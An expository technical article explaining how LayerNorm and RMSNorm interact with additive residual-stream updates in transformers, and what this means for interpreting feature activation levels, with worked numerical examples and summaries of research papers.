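# Layer normalization, residual updates and the meaning of activation levels in transformers

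## How a transformer stores and reads its internal state

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token in the text. The vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The network changes each vector dozens or hundreds of times between input and output, usually by adding another vector to it.

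Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their answers, spend much of their time reading these vectors. They may find that some part of the vector tracks whether the text is in French, and then want to know how strongly. The size of the number they find can mislead them, because in most models the parts of the network that use the vector receive a rescaled copy that doesn't preserve its overall length. A number that is large in the original may be small in the copy.

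### One token's path through the network

In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the last token is "of". The network first looks up this token in the embedding, a learned table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "of" is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector for this token.

Next, an attention block compares a normalized copy of the stream with normalized copies of the earlier tokens' streams and mixes information from the tokens that match best. The network adds the result to the stream, which is how something about "Eiffel" can reach the position of "of". Then an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small network that handles each token on its own) takes a normalized copy of the updated stream and multiplies it out to a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. It applies a nonlinear function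 and multiplies the result back down to the original width, and the network adds that to the stream too. One attention block and one MLP block make up a layer.

Both blocks follow the same equation:

h ← h + F(Norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream for one token, F is the attention or MLP block, and Norm is the normalization step. (In lower case, the norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, a different thing.) The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value of h. For an attention block, F also takes in the normalized vectors of the earlier tokens. The term F(Norm(h)) is the update. After k blocks the stream holds the embedding e plus every update so far:

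hₖ = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

The accumulated state is the sum of the embedding and all the updates so far. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers that each add two updates, so its final state is the sum of an embedding and 192 updates.

After the last layer, the network normalizes the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each row gives one output score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that the final normalization prevents researchers from reading a direction in the residual stream directly as a change in the logits. The same addition to the stream changes the logit for a token such as "Paris" less when the rest of the vector is longer.

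The additive design came from image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) observed that making a plain network deeper could make it worse, even on its own training data. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, their 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for their 18-layer network. They then had each small group of layers compute a change F(x) and added the input back, so that the output was y = F(x) + x. With these residual connections, the 34-layer network's error rate fell to 25.0 percent, while the 18-layer network's barely changed. They suggested that when a layer has little to contribute, training can push the change towards zero more easily than it can teach several nonlinear layers to reproduce their input. They also found that the learned changes were generally small.

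The name "residual stream" spread through *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 Anthropic study by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing. Each block reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding. Most later interpretability work takes this picture for granted. To simplify the mathematics, Elhage and colleagues left out normalization, on the grounds that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This is reasonable for many purposes, but a study of activation levels has to include that scaling, because it differs for each token and each depth.

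### The two normalization formulas

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed LayerNorm as a replacement for batch normalization, which takes its statistics across a batch of training examples and so copes badly with small batches and with sequences of varying length. LayerNorm takes its statistics from a single vector. For a vector x with n entries x₁ to xₙ, it computes

μ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

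σ = √[ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² ]

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

The sums run over all n entries, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ. During training, the network learns one gain gᵢ and one bias bᵢ per entry, and these are the same for every token. Practical versions divide by √(σ² + ε) instead of σ, where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero; *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as an example. Ba and colleagues normalized the summed inputs to a layer of neurons, mainly with recurrent networks in mind. A transformer applies the same formula to the residual stream.

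Many newer models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*:

RMS(x) = √[ (1/n) Σ xᵢ² ]

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x)

RMS(x) is the root mean square of the entries, and gᵢ is again a learned gain. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that LayerNorm succeeded because of the rescaling and that subtracting the mean contributed little. Their experiments support this. A recurrent model scored 22.4 with RMSNorm and 22.6 with LayerNorm on one English–German translation test, and 23.7 and 23.6 on a second. Across their models, RMSNorm cut the running time by 7 to 64 percent.

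For example, suppose the input vector is (1, 3, 5, 7), with every gain set to 1 and every bias to 0. Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is about 2.24, so LayerNorm returns roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Its root mean square is about 4.58, so RMSNorm returns roughly (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). Multiplying the input vector by 10 leaves both outputs unchanged, apart from the tiny effect of ε.

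After training, the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias are fixed linear operations, and Heimersheim notes that one can fold them into the weights of the neighbouring layers. Either formula then reduces to dividing the vector by a single number that depends on that vector.

### Where the normalization sits

The block equation above describes pre-norm, in which each block normalizes what it reads but leaves the stream itself unnormalized. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, meaning it normalized the stream after every addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a post-norm model has large expected gradients near its output at the start of training, so it needs a warm-up period of very small learning steps. On a German–English translation task, the post-norm model scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without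 it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without warm-up. Post-norm has remained less stable even with better training recipes. *SiameseNorm* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models of both kinds at three learning rates, and at the middle rate the post-norm model diverged while the pre-norm model trained normally. The drawback of pre-norm is that nothing limits the length of the stream, which tends to grow with depth.

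Some recent models normalize what a block writes. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) classified 16 open models by where they apply normalization, and 12 were pre-norm.

| Design | Equation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | h ← h + F(Norm(h)) | Llama, Mistral, Qwen, GPT-OSS |
| Post-norm | h ← Norm(h + F(h)) | the original transformer, BERT |
| Peri-norm | h ← h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | Gemma 2, GLM-4 |
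| Output-only | h ← h + Norm(F(h)) | OLMo 2 |

Papers disagree about where OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies normalization. *Peri-LN* (2025) and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) both classify it as peri-norm, whereas Srivastava and Kanan find that it normalizes only the output of each block. If Srivastava and Kanan are right, OLMo 2's blocks read the stream at its raw scale, and the argument that every reader of the stream discards its length does not apply to them.

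A few of the largest models of 2026 no longer use a single stream updated by plain addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that carries several parallel streams for each token. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes back to all of them, and between layers a matrix mixes the streams with one another. The matrix has non-negative entries, and each row and column sums to one, which stops the mixing from amplifying the state. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes another design, Attention Residuals, in which each layer's input is a learned weighted average of the embedding and all the earlier updates instead of their running sum. The weights depend on normalized copies of those updates. Kimi, the model team of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, names Attention Residuals as one of the two architectural changes behind its 2.8-trillion-parameter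 model K3 in the model's announcement. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most tools for reading activations implicitly assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly to models with several.

### Features, directions and projections

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" loosely for a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the text being in French, a quotation still being open, or the current word naming a city. A common working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, given by a unit vector d, and that the network represents more of the feature by moving the stream further along d.

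Elhage and colleagues give a reason to look for directions in the stream rather than read its entries one by one. If normalization is left aside, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The design therefore does not make the 57th entry, for example, a more natural unit of meaning than any other direction.

To measure how far the stream points along d, one takes the projection, which is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results):

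raw level = d · h = ‖h‖ cos θ

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of h and θ is the angle between h and the feature direction d, so the raw level depends on both the length of h and how closely h lines up with the feature. The normalized level, d · Norm(h), is the same projection taken after the normalization step. It is the level available to the next block in a pre-norm model.

A feature's raw level and its normalized level can move in opposite directions. For example, in a stream with 1,024 entries and an RMSNorm whose gains are all 1, the divisor is the norm divided by 32. Suppose that early in the network the state has norm 64 and a raw level of 6 for "French". The divisor is 2, so the normalized level is 3. Several layers later, the blocks in between have raised the raw level to 8, but other updates have raised the norm to 640. The divisor is now 20, so the next block receives a normalized level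 of 0.4. A plot of the raw level would show the feature strengthening by a third, even though the level reaching the next block had fallen by almost nine tenths.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers don't know the feature directions in advance, and there may be far more features than the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons communicate through it. If there are more features than dimensions, their directions must overlap, and a projection onto one direction picks up traces of many features.

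A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling them apart. It is a small separate network, trained on activation vectors collected from the model under study. Given such a vector x, it computes a strength fᵢ for each entry i in a large dictionary and then rebuilds x from the entries with non-zero strength:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The vector wᵢ detects entry i, and the number cᵢ acts as a threshold. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most entries drop out. Each dᵢ is a dictionary direction, usually of length one, b is a constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the basic version, training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small:

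‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many or strong entries, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Some later versions drop the second term and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries. The dictionary typically has many times more entries than the stream has dimensions, yet only a handful are active on any one token. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers look at the texts where it is strongest. Heimersheim cites Cunningham et al. (2023) and Bricken et al. (2023) among the studies that made progress on the residual stream this way.

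When people say how active a feature is, they usually mean its strength fᵢ. This is close to a raw level but not identical, because the detecting vector wᵢ can differ from dᵢ and the threshold subtracts some amount. The strength also depends on whether the researcher trained the SAE on the accumulated state, a normalized copy of it, or the updates of a single block, so the same "feature" may have different strengths on the same token.

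### What is in dispute

In a pre-norm model, every block reads Norm(h) rather than h, and the logits are also computed from a normalized vector. The effect of a raw level of 8 therefore depends on the length of the rest of the vector, which is a reason to doubt that raw levels mean anything on their own. However, blocks write to the stream at its raw scale, so to cancel a level of 8, a later block must write −8, whatever the normalized level is. How strongly this supports treating raw levels as meaningful depends on what trained models do and on whether the length of the stream carries information of its own.

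A researcher can also choose whether to read a feature from the accumulated state or from a layer's update, and the two can give different results. Suppose that layer 5 writes "French" into the stream and no later block touches that direction. At layer 20, a tool trained on the state will still detect the feature, although layer 20 did not contribute to it, while a tool trained on layer 20's updates will detect nothing. If layer 21 then erases the feature by writing its negative, the update has a large negative component along the French direction, but the resulting state has none. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such erasure in neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights.

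## What normalization removes and what it keeps

A pre-norm block receives Norm(h), so two states with the same normalized form affect it in the same way, even if their raw levels differ greatly. The formulas for LayerNorm and RMSNorm determine which states share a normalized form.

### Changes that leave the output the same

Multiply every entry of a state h by a positive number c. The mean becomes cμ and the standard deviation becomes cσ, so the central step of LayerNorm gives

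(c·hᵢ − c·μ) / (c·σ) = (hᵢ − μ) / σ

and c cancels. It cancels in RMSNorm too, because RMS(ch) = c · RMS(h). The gain and bias act only after this division and so receive the same numbers as before. For both methods, then,

Norm(ch) = Norm(h) for every c > 0

LayerNorm removes a vector's overall scale, which Ba and colleagues counted as a benefit. In a recurrent network, the inputs to the neurons tend to grow or shrink at every step, and LayerNorm stops these changes from building up. Opposite directions remain distinct, because multiplying a vector by a negative number flips the sign of the normalized vector.

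The equality is exact only without the small constant ε that practical versions include. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) shows that ε makes the divided vector too short, and more so when the input is short. With 1,024 entries and ε = 10⁻⁵, the PyTorch default, a state of norm 10 comes out about 0.005 percent too short, and a state of norm 0.1 about 30 percent. The output therefore keeps some information about the input's length, but only for states close to zero.

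LayerNorm has a second invariance. Adding the same number k to every entry raises the mean by k as well, and the subtraction cancels it:

LayerNorm(h + k𝟏) = LayerNorm(h)

Here 𝟏 is the vector (1, 1, …, 1). RMSNorm lacks this invariance. For example, adding 10 to each entry of (1, 3, 5, 7) doesn't change the LayerNorm output, but it changes the RMSNorm output from (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53) to (0.78, 0.92, 1.06, 1.20).

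In a pre-norm model, LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the residual stream before each block reads it, so no block uses the mean. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu et al., 2023) shows that the mean can therefore be removed from the whole network. The method subtracts the mean from the embedding, adjusts the last weight matrix and bias of each block so that every update has zero mean, and replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which gives the same result on a zero-mean vector. The converted model computes the same function and runs 1 to 10 percent faster. When measuring raw levels in a LayerNorm model, one should first subtract the mean from any feature direction whose mean is not zero, because otherwise the projection includes a quantity that has no effect on any block.

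In practice, the mean that LayerNorm subtracts is usually small. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through five LayerNorm models and two RMSNorm models and measured the angle between each state and the all-ones vector. A state with zero mean is at 90 degrees. The average angle was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees for six of the models and 101.5 degrees for GPT-2 XL, an angle at which the mean accounts for about 4 percent of a state's squared length. The average norms in the seven models ranged from 12 to 812, so ε makes no practical difference to an average state.

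### A projection and a rescaling

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits LayerNorm into two geometric steps. The first step subtracts the mean, which projects the vector onto the hyperplane orthogonal to 𝟏, where the entries sum to zero. The projected vector h′ has norm √n·σ, because σ is the root mean square of its entries. The second step divides h′ by σ, so every vector ends up with the same norm, √n.

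RMSNorm has only the second step, and its divisor is ‖h‖/√n. Without the gain and bias, the two methods are

LayerNorm(h) = √n · h′ / ‖h′‖

RMSNorm(h) = √n · h / ‖h‖

RMSNorm puts every state on a sphere of radius √n, and LayerNorm puts every state on the slice of that sphere where the entries sum to zero. Riechers adds that the learned gain stretches the sphere along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid, and the learned bias shifts it away from the origin.

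The stretch is large enough to matter. Gupta and colleagues found that normalization before attention turned the vector by 11 to 49 degrees on average, depending on the model. Dividing by a number can't turn a vector. In the two Llama models, which use RMSNorm with a gain and no bias, the gain alone must account for the average turns of 17 and 20 degrees. For RMSNorm with gain vector g, the normalized level along a direction d is

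d · RMSNorm(h) = (g⊙d) · h / RMS(h)

where g⊙d multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The normalized level along d is thus a rescaled projection of the raw state on a different direction, g⊙d. Folding the gain into the next block's weights removes this mismatch, and the examples below assume that all gains are 1.

### Why nothing can restore the length

RMSNorm gives the same output for all states on one ray from the origin. LayerNorm does so for all states on a half-plane. Brody and colleagues describe this half-plane as the states αv + β𝟏 with α > 0, where v is any unit vector with zero mean, and LayerNorm maps all of them to √n·v. RMSNorm therefore loses one number per vector, the length, and LayerNorm also loses the mean. No calculation on the output alone can recover them.

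The learned gain and bias can't restore what LayerNorm removes either, as Gupta and colleagues explain. Batch normalization uses one mean and one standard deviation per entry, shared by all vectors, so a network could in principle learn a gain and bias that exactly reverse it. LayerNorm computes a new mean and standard deviation for each vector, so one fixed gain and bias can't reverse it for every vector.

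In a pre-norm transformer, the loss affects only the copy that a block receives, because the residual stream keeps its own length. Normalization maps many possible vectors to the same output, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that separate them, which rules out the first case. Random initialization then avoids the exceptional set with probability one, and the paper shows that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. The proof requires a smooth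 activation function and a positive ε.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from the states at a single layer by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. If a state's direction identifies the prompt, it also determines the state's length in principle. But a block would have to compute the length from the direction, and the theorem gives no reason to think this is easy.

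### LayerNorm's dead direction

Mean subtraction also restricts what can come out of LayerNorm. Let z be the vector after projection and rescaling, so that its entries sum to zero. The gain turns each entry zᵢ into gᵢzᵢ. Weight each result by 1/gᵢ, and the gains cancel:

Σ (1/gᵢ) · gᵢzᵢ = Σ zᵢ = 0

The component of LayerNorm's output along the direction (1/g₁, …, 1/gₙ), where the gᵢ are the gains, is a constant set by the bias and does not depend on the input. Riechers derived this direction in 2024. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, call it a dead direction and note that it can be computed from the gains without running the model. They compared it with the direction in which the outputs of 14 transformers varied least. At random initialization, the cosine between the two was at least 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match) in all nine LayerNorm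 models. In the five RMSNorm models, the match was no better than chance. In trained models, they found further directions with almost no variation, which come from what the model has learned and not from the normalization formula.

RMSNorm has no fixed dead direction because it does not apply the projection that creates one in LayerNorm. Shirodkar and Narayanan prove this with a counterexample in which the inputs point equally often in every direction. The rescaled vectors then do too, so the output varies along every direction as long as no gain is zero. The practical consequence is therefore limited to LayerNorm, where a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs can never learn anything from the dead direction because the outputs do not vary along it.

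### Keys that attention cannot select

Brody and colleagues found that both steps of LayerNorm can help attention. Each candidate token's score is the dot product of its key vector and the query vector of the token that is attending. The candidate with the highest score receives the most attention. Brody and colleagues group all the weight matrices with the query, so a key in their analysis is the vector that enters the attention block.

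Suppose four tokens have the keys (4, 0), (0, 4), (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The fourth key is the average of the other three, so for any query its score is the average of their scores and can never be higher than all of them. Even with the query (1, 1), which has the same direction as the fourth key, that key scores 2 while the first two score 4. The same holds for any key inside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Brody and colleagues call such a key unselectable.

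Rescaling solves this. RMSNorm turns the four keys into (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the query (1, 1) gives scores of 1.41, 1.41, −2 and 2, so the fourth key scores highest. A point on a sphere is never inside the convex hull of other points on the same sphere, so every distinct key has some query for which it scores highest. Multiplying all the keys by the same non-zero gains doesn't change this.

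Brody and colleagues trained small language models, with four layers and only eight entries per vector, to see how often the problem arises. Without the rescaling step, 51 percent of the keys in the first layer and 32 to 37 percent in the other three were unselectable, compared with none when the step was included. In a model with ordinary LayerNorm, 22 to 45 percent of the vectors would have been unselectable just before normalization. The model without rescaling also had a higher loss on both training and test data.

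The projection step helped with a different task, finding the most common token in a sequence. The simplest solution is to attend equally to every token and average the results. Because LayerNorm makes every key orthogonal to 𝟏, a query along 𝟏 scores zero against all of them and spreads attention evenly. A one-layer model learned to use such queries, and a version without the projection needed three times as many training steps. Brody and colleagues say that both effects matter mainly in small models. In a space with thousands of dimensions, one vector rarely falls inside the convex hull of the others, so these results are weak evidence about what large models need from normalization.

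### How an unrelated update changes a reading

The rescaling that gives all keys the same norm also makes each feature's normalized level depend on everything else in the state. Suppose a state consists of two features with orthogonal directions and raw levels of 3 and 4, so its norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Under RMSNorm, the first feature has a normalized level of (3/5)√n = 0.6√n.

Now a block writes 12 along a third direction, orthogonal to both. The norm becomes √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13, and the first feature's normalized level falls to 3/13, or about 0.23, times √n, although its raw level is still 3. If the block had instead erased the second feature by writing −4 along its direction, the norm would have dropped to 3 and the first feature's normalized level would have risen to 1.0 times √n.

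Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, give the general form. They treat a state as a sum of parts, such as one for the token's position, one for its identity and one for the identity of the previous token. A linear map can extract the position part from the raw state. Applied to the normalized state, the same map gives (up to the constant √n)

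x_position / ‖x_position + x_identity + x_previous‖

and the other parts now affect the result through the divisor. This interference disappears only if the total norm is the same for all tokens. When the parts vary independently, that requires each part to have a constant length and to be orthogonal to the rest.

Menary and colleagues then measured how closely a trained model meets this condition. In a small pre-norm transformer trained on addition problems, 90 percent of the states that attention drew on had norms within 20 percent of the median. They also added random noise to the lengths of the query, key and value vectors (a value vector holds the information that attention copies from a token). Noise of 1 percent in every layer reduced accuracy by about 10 percent. Most of the drop came from attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) that spread their attention over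 several tokens.

Heads that focused on a single token were more stable, partly because changing the length of the query multiplies all of its scores by the same factor, which leaves the highest-scoring token the same. Changes in the lengths of the keys, however, can alter the order. When Menary and colleagues disturbed one layer at a time, 11 percent noise made a focused head switch to a different token in about 1 percent of cases.

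These experiments measure sensitivity to artificial noise. Menary and colleagues did not observe one feature disturbing another in normal operation, and they expect a fully trained model to handle such interference well on familiar inputs. They also tried applying normalization after the query, key and value maps, which in theory avoids the strict condition on lengths. That model was about as accurate on familiar problems (91.0 percent against 91.4) but much less accurate on more complex ones (46.8 percent against 66.7). The interference follows from the mathematics, but these results don't show that it harms trained models.

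### What a block can still read

Normalization preserves the direction of the state, except that LayerNorm subtracts the mean and the gain and bias apply a fixed change. It also preserves the ratio between features at the same token. In the example above, the ratio of the first two features is 3 to 4 both before and after the write of 12, in the raw state and in its normalized copy.

Comparing raw levels between tokens is less safe. Suppose the first feature has a raw level of 3 at one token, where the norm is 5, and a raw level of 6 at another, where the norm is 13. The raw level is twice as high at the second token, but the normalized levels are 0.60√n and 0.46√n, so the next block receives the feature more strongly at the first token.

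Absolute levels regain their meaning after normalization, because the weights and biases that act on them are fixed numbers. An MLP neuron with the ReLU function computes

ReLU(w · Norm(h) + b)

where w is its weight vector and b its bias. Suppose the state has 1,024 entries, so that √n is 32, and that w is the direction of the first feature and b is −10. Before the write of 12, the feature's normalized level is 19.2 and the neuron's output is 9.2. Afterwards the level is 7.4, and the output is zero. The unrelated write has switched the neuron off. In effect, the bias sets a threshold on the angle between the state and the feature direction: this neuron is active only when the angle is less than about 72 degrees.

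The final prediction also depends on the absolute normalized levels. Softmax depends on the differences between logits, so reducing every normalized level by the same factor makes the model less confident. Some neurons affect the output in this way, through the final normalization.

Normalization can even do some computing itself. If the rest of the state has a fixed length c and is orthogonal to the feature, a raw level of x has a normalized level of

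√n · x / √(x² + c²)

This is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight when x is much smaller than c and levels off towards √n when x is much larger. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, explores how a network could use this curve. Stretching the data along one direction before normalization pushes most points towards the flat ends, which could turn a continuous quantity such as temperature into roughly two values, hot and cold.

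Shifting the data before normalization can fold it, so that opposite extremes land on the same point. For example, if very cold is at (−1, 0), typical at (0, 1) and very hot at (1, 0), adding 2 to the first coordinate moves them to (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Rescaling to length 1 then gives first coordinates of 1, 0.89 and 1, so very cold and very hot coincide while typical stays separate. Conjecture trained small networks whose only nonlinear step was normalization, and the networks learned to separate two interlocking spirals. This shows that normalization can perform such computations, but not that large language models use it to do so.

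### How raw levels can partly survive

Raw levels can stay meaningful if they fall on the straight part of the S-shaped curve. If every token's state has an extra component of 100 along one fixed direction orthogonal to the features, its norm is always a little over 100, and an ordinary update barely changes it.

| State | Raw level of first feature | Norm | Normalized level ÷ √n |
|---|---|---|---|
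| Levels 3 and 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| The same, after a write of 12 | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| Levels 3 and 4, with a constant 100 | 3 | 100.12 | 0.0300 |
| The same, after a write of 12 | 3 | 100.84 | 0.0297 |

The write of 12 cuts the reading by more than 60 percent without the constant component, but changes it by only 0.7 percent when the constant is present. The constant also makes comparisons between tokens reliable. If both tokens in the earlier comparison have it, their raw levels of 3 and 6 give readings of 0.030 and 0.059 times √n, which are almost exactly proportional to those levels.

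The arrangement makes the readings about 20 times smaller, so the next block needs weights about 20 times larger to get the same effect. It also works only while the constant dominates. An orthogonal write of size w reduces a reading by a fraction of roughly w²/(2C²), where C is the size of the constant and w is much smaller than C. With a constant of 100, a write of 14 reduces a reading by about 1 percent, but a write of 100 reduces it by 29 percent.

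A commenter on an online forum for AI alignment research recalled that some GPT-2 models have a direction of very large magnitude in their residual streams, and suggested that it might preserve some information about scale through LayerNorm. The commenter offered no measurements, but compared the idea to StyleGAN, an image generator that produced strong local spikes. StyleGAN's developers suspected that a spike could dominate the statistics used in normalization and so set the scale of everything else. The spikes disappeared when they removed the normalization step.

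Later work on language models supports part of this idea. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a few fixed coordinates were unusually large at nearly all tokens in four open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They call these coordinates residual sinks and distinguish them from massive activations, which appear mostly at a few token positions. In one of their own models, the gain for such a coordinate was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. The coordinate therefore has a large effect on the divisor but contributes little to the output. In the example above, with √n equal to 32 and a gain of 0.004, the constant of 100 would contribute 0.13 to the normalized vector, compared with 1.6 from the two features together.

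Qiu and colleagues also tested whether models depend on these large values. They used a 2-billion-parameter model with a gate in its attention blocks that suppresses most massive activations, so that residual sinks were the main large values left. Capping every activation at 10 raised the loss slightly, by 0.003. They then removed the cap and added a small learned gate after each normalization step, which gave the model a direct way to rescale its normalized vectors. The largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved by 0.006. The large values shrank once the model had another way to rescale, which suggests that it had been using them for that purpose and that they were not an accident of training.

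Qiu and colleagues conclude that the large coordinates rescale the rest of the vector, which differs slightly from the forum comment's proposal. A coordinate with the same value at every token would hold the divisor steady and keep normalized levels roughly proportional to raw ones, while one that varied from token to token would scale all the other features up or down together. Their experiments show that models use large coordinates to control the divisor, but did not test whether this makes raw levels easier to compare.

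## What follows from building the state by addition

Each update joins the unnormalized state, so how much it changes the input to later blocks depends on the length of that state. Because the state is the embedding plus every update so far, the raw level along a feature direction d is a running total as well:

d · hₖ = d · e + d · u₁ + … + d · uₖ

An update at right angles to d adds nothing to this total, however long it is.

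### The parallel and perpendicular parts of an update

Any update Δ to a state h has a part that points along h and a part at right angles to it:

Δ = αh + Δ⊥, where α = (Δ · h) / ‖h‖²

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, call these the parallel and perpendicular components. The new state is

h′ = (1 + α)h + Δ⊥

For example, take the state (6, 8, 0), which has norm 10, and the update (3, 4, 20). Their dot product is 50, so α is 0.5. The parallel part is (3, 4, 0) and the perpendicular part is (0, 0, 20). If the block wrote only the parallel part, the state would become (9, 12, 0). This has the same direction as before, so RMSNorm would give the next block exactly the same input. The full update produces (9, 12, 20), which has norm 25, and the direction moves from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). (For LayerNorm,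 one first subtracts the mean from both vectors.)

As long as 1 + α is positive, the angle θ of the turn satisfies

tan θ = ‖Δ⊥‖ / ((1 + α)‖h‖)

The update turns the state by 53 degrees here. Without the parallel part, the turn would have been 63 degrees, because the same perpendicular write would have been added to a shorter state. Normalization removes a pure rescaling from the next block's input, but the added length means that every perpendicular write turns the state less.

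In *Revisiting Residual Connections*, Oh, Cho and colleagues (2025) suspected that parallel writes waste a block's capacity, and trained image classifiers that add only Δ⊥. A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.1 to 75.5 percent. Results for convolutional networks were mixed, and one network's accuracy fell from 77.9 to 77.4 percent on a smaller dataset. Language models with ordinary addition write substantial parallel parts, as He and colleagues found.

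### The norm as resistance to change

Multiply a state by c just before a block reads it. The normalized copy stays the same, so the block writes the same update Δ. The new state is

ch + Δ = c(h + Δ/c)

which has the same direction as h + Δ/c. The update has lost a factor of c in relative weight. If the state in the example were (60, 80, 0), the update (3, 4, 20) would turn it by 11 degrees instead of 53. The block after that would then receive a different input, so the rescaling is invisible to one reader only. Later updates lose weight in the same way, since their inputs have a fixed length and nothing makes them grow by c to match.

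Rescaling leaves the normalized states and the logits unchanged throughout the network only if it multiplies the embedding and every update by the same factor c, which makes every raw state c times as long. Two models can therefore compute the same function with raw levels that differ by a factor of 100. A raw level needs a unit, and the natural one is the size of the updates in the same model.

*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge et al., 2025) derives the same resistance for a simplified transformer with continuous depth. In a pre-norm model, a state's direction turns at a speed equal to the size of the update's component perpendicular to the state, divided by the state's norm. The parallel component sets how fast the norm grows.

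Addition tends to increase this resistance with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) writes the new squared norm as

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · Δ + ‖Δ‖²

The norm can fall only if the update points far enough against the state for the middle term to outweigh the last. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, work out a neutral case where the embedding and every update have length 1 and each update is perpendicular to the state. After l updates the norm is √(1 + l). The first update turns the state by 45 degrees, the tenth by 18 and the hundredth by 6.

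Addition ignores order, however, so all hundred updates have equal weight in the final sum. The early ones had more influence only on the blocks that read the stream while it was still short. Neighbouring states also come to point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.995 between the states before and after the hundredth update. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) likewise shows that accumulated states remain similar across layers even when the updates are unrelated.

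Later blocks could compensate by writing longer updates. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that this requires larger weights, and weight decay, a common training penalty, discourages them. Figliolia and Millidge add that a block's weights can match only the average norm at its depth. If a block writes updates of length 10 perpendicular to the state, it turns a state of norm 100, typical at that depth, by about 6 degrees, a state of norm 30 by about 18 degrees, and a state of norm 300 by about 2 degrees.

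A block could work out the length of an individual state if some component had the same raw level C at every token, because that component's normalized level would be √n · C/‖h‖. Figliolia and Millidge's conclusion that a block has no way to adapt to this length is therefore too strong. The very large coordinates found in several open models are possible candidates for such a component, although small gains suppress some of them before they reach any block.

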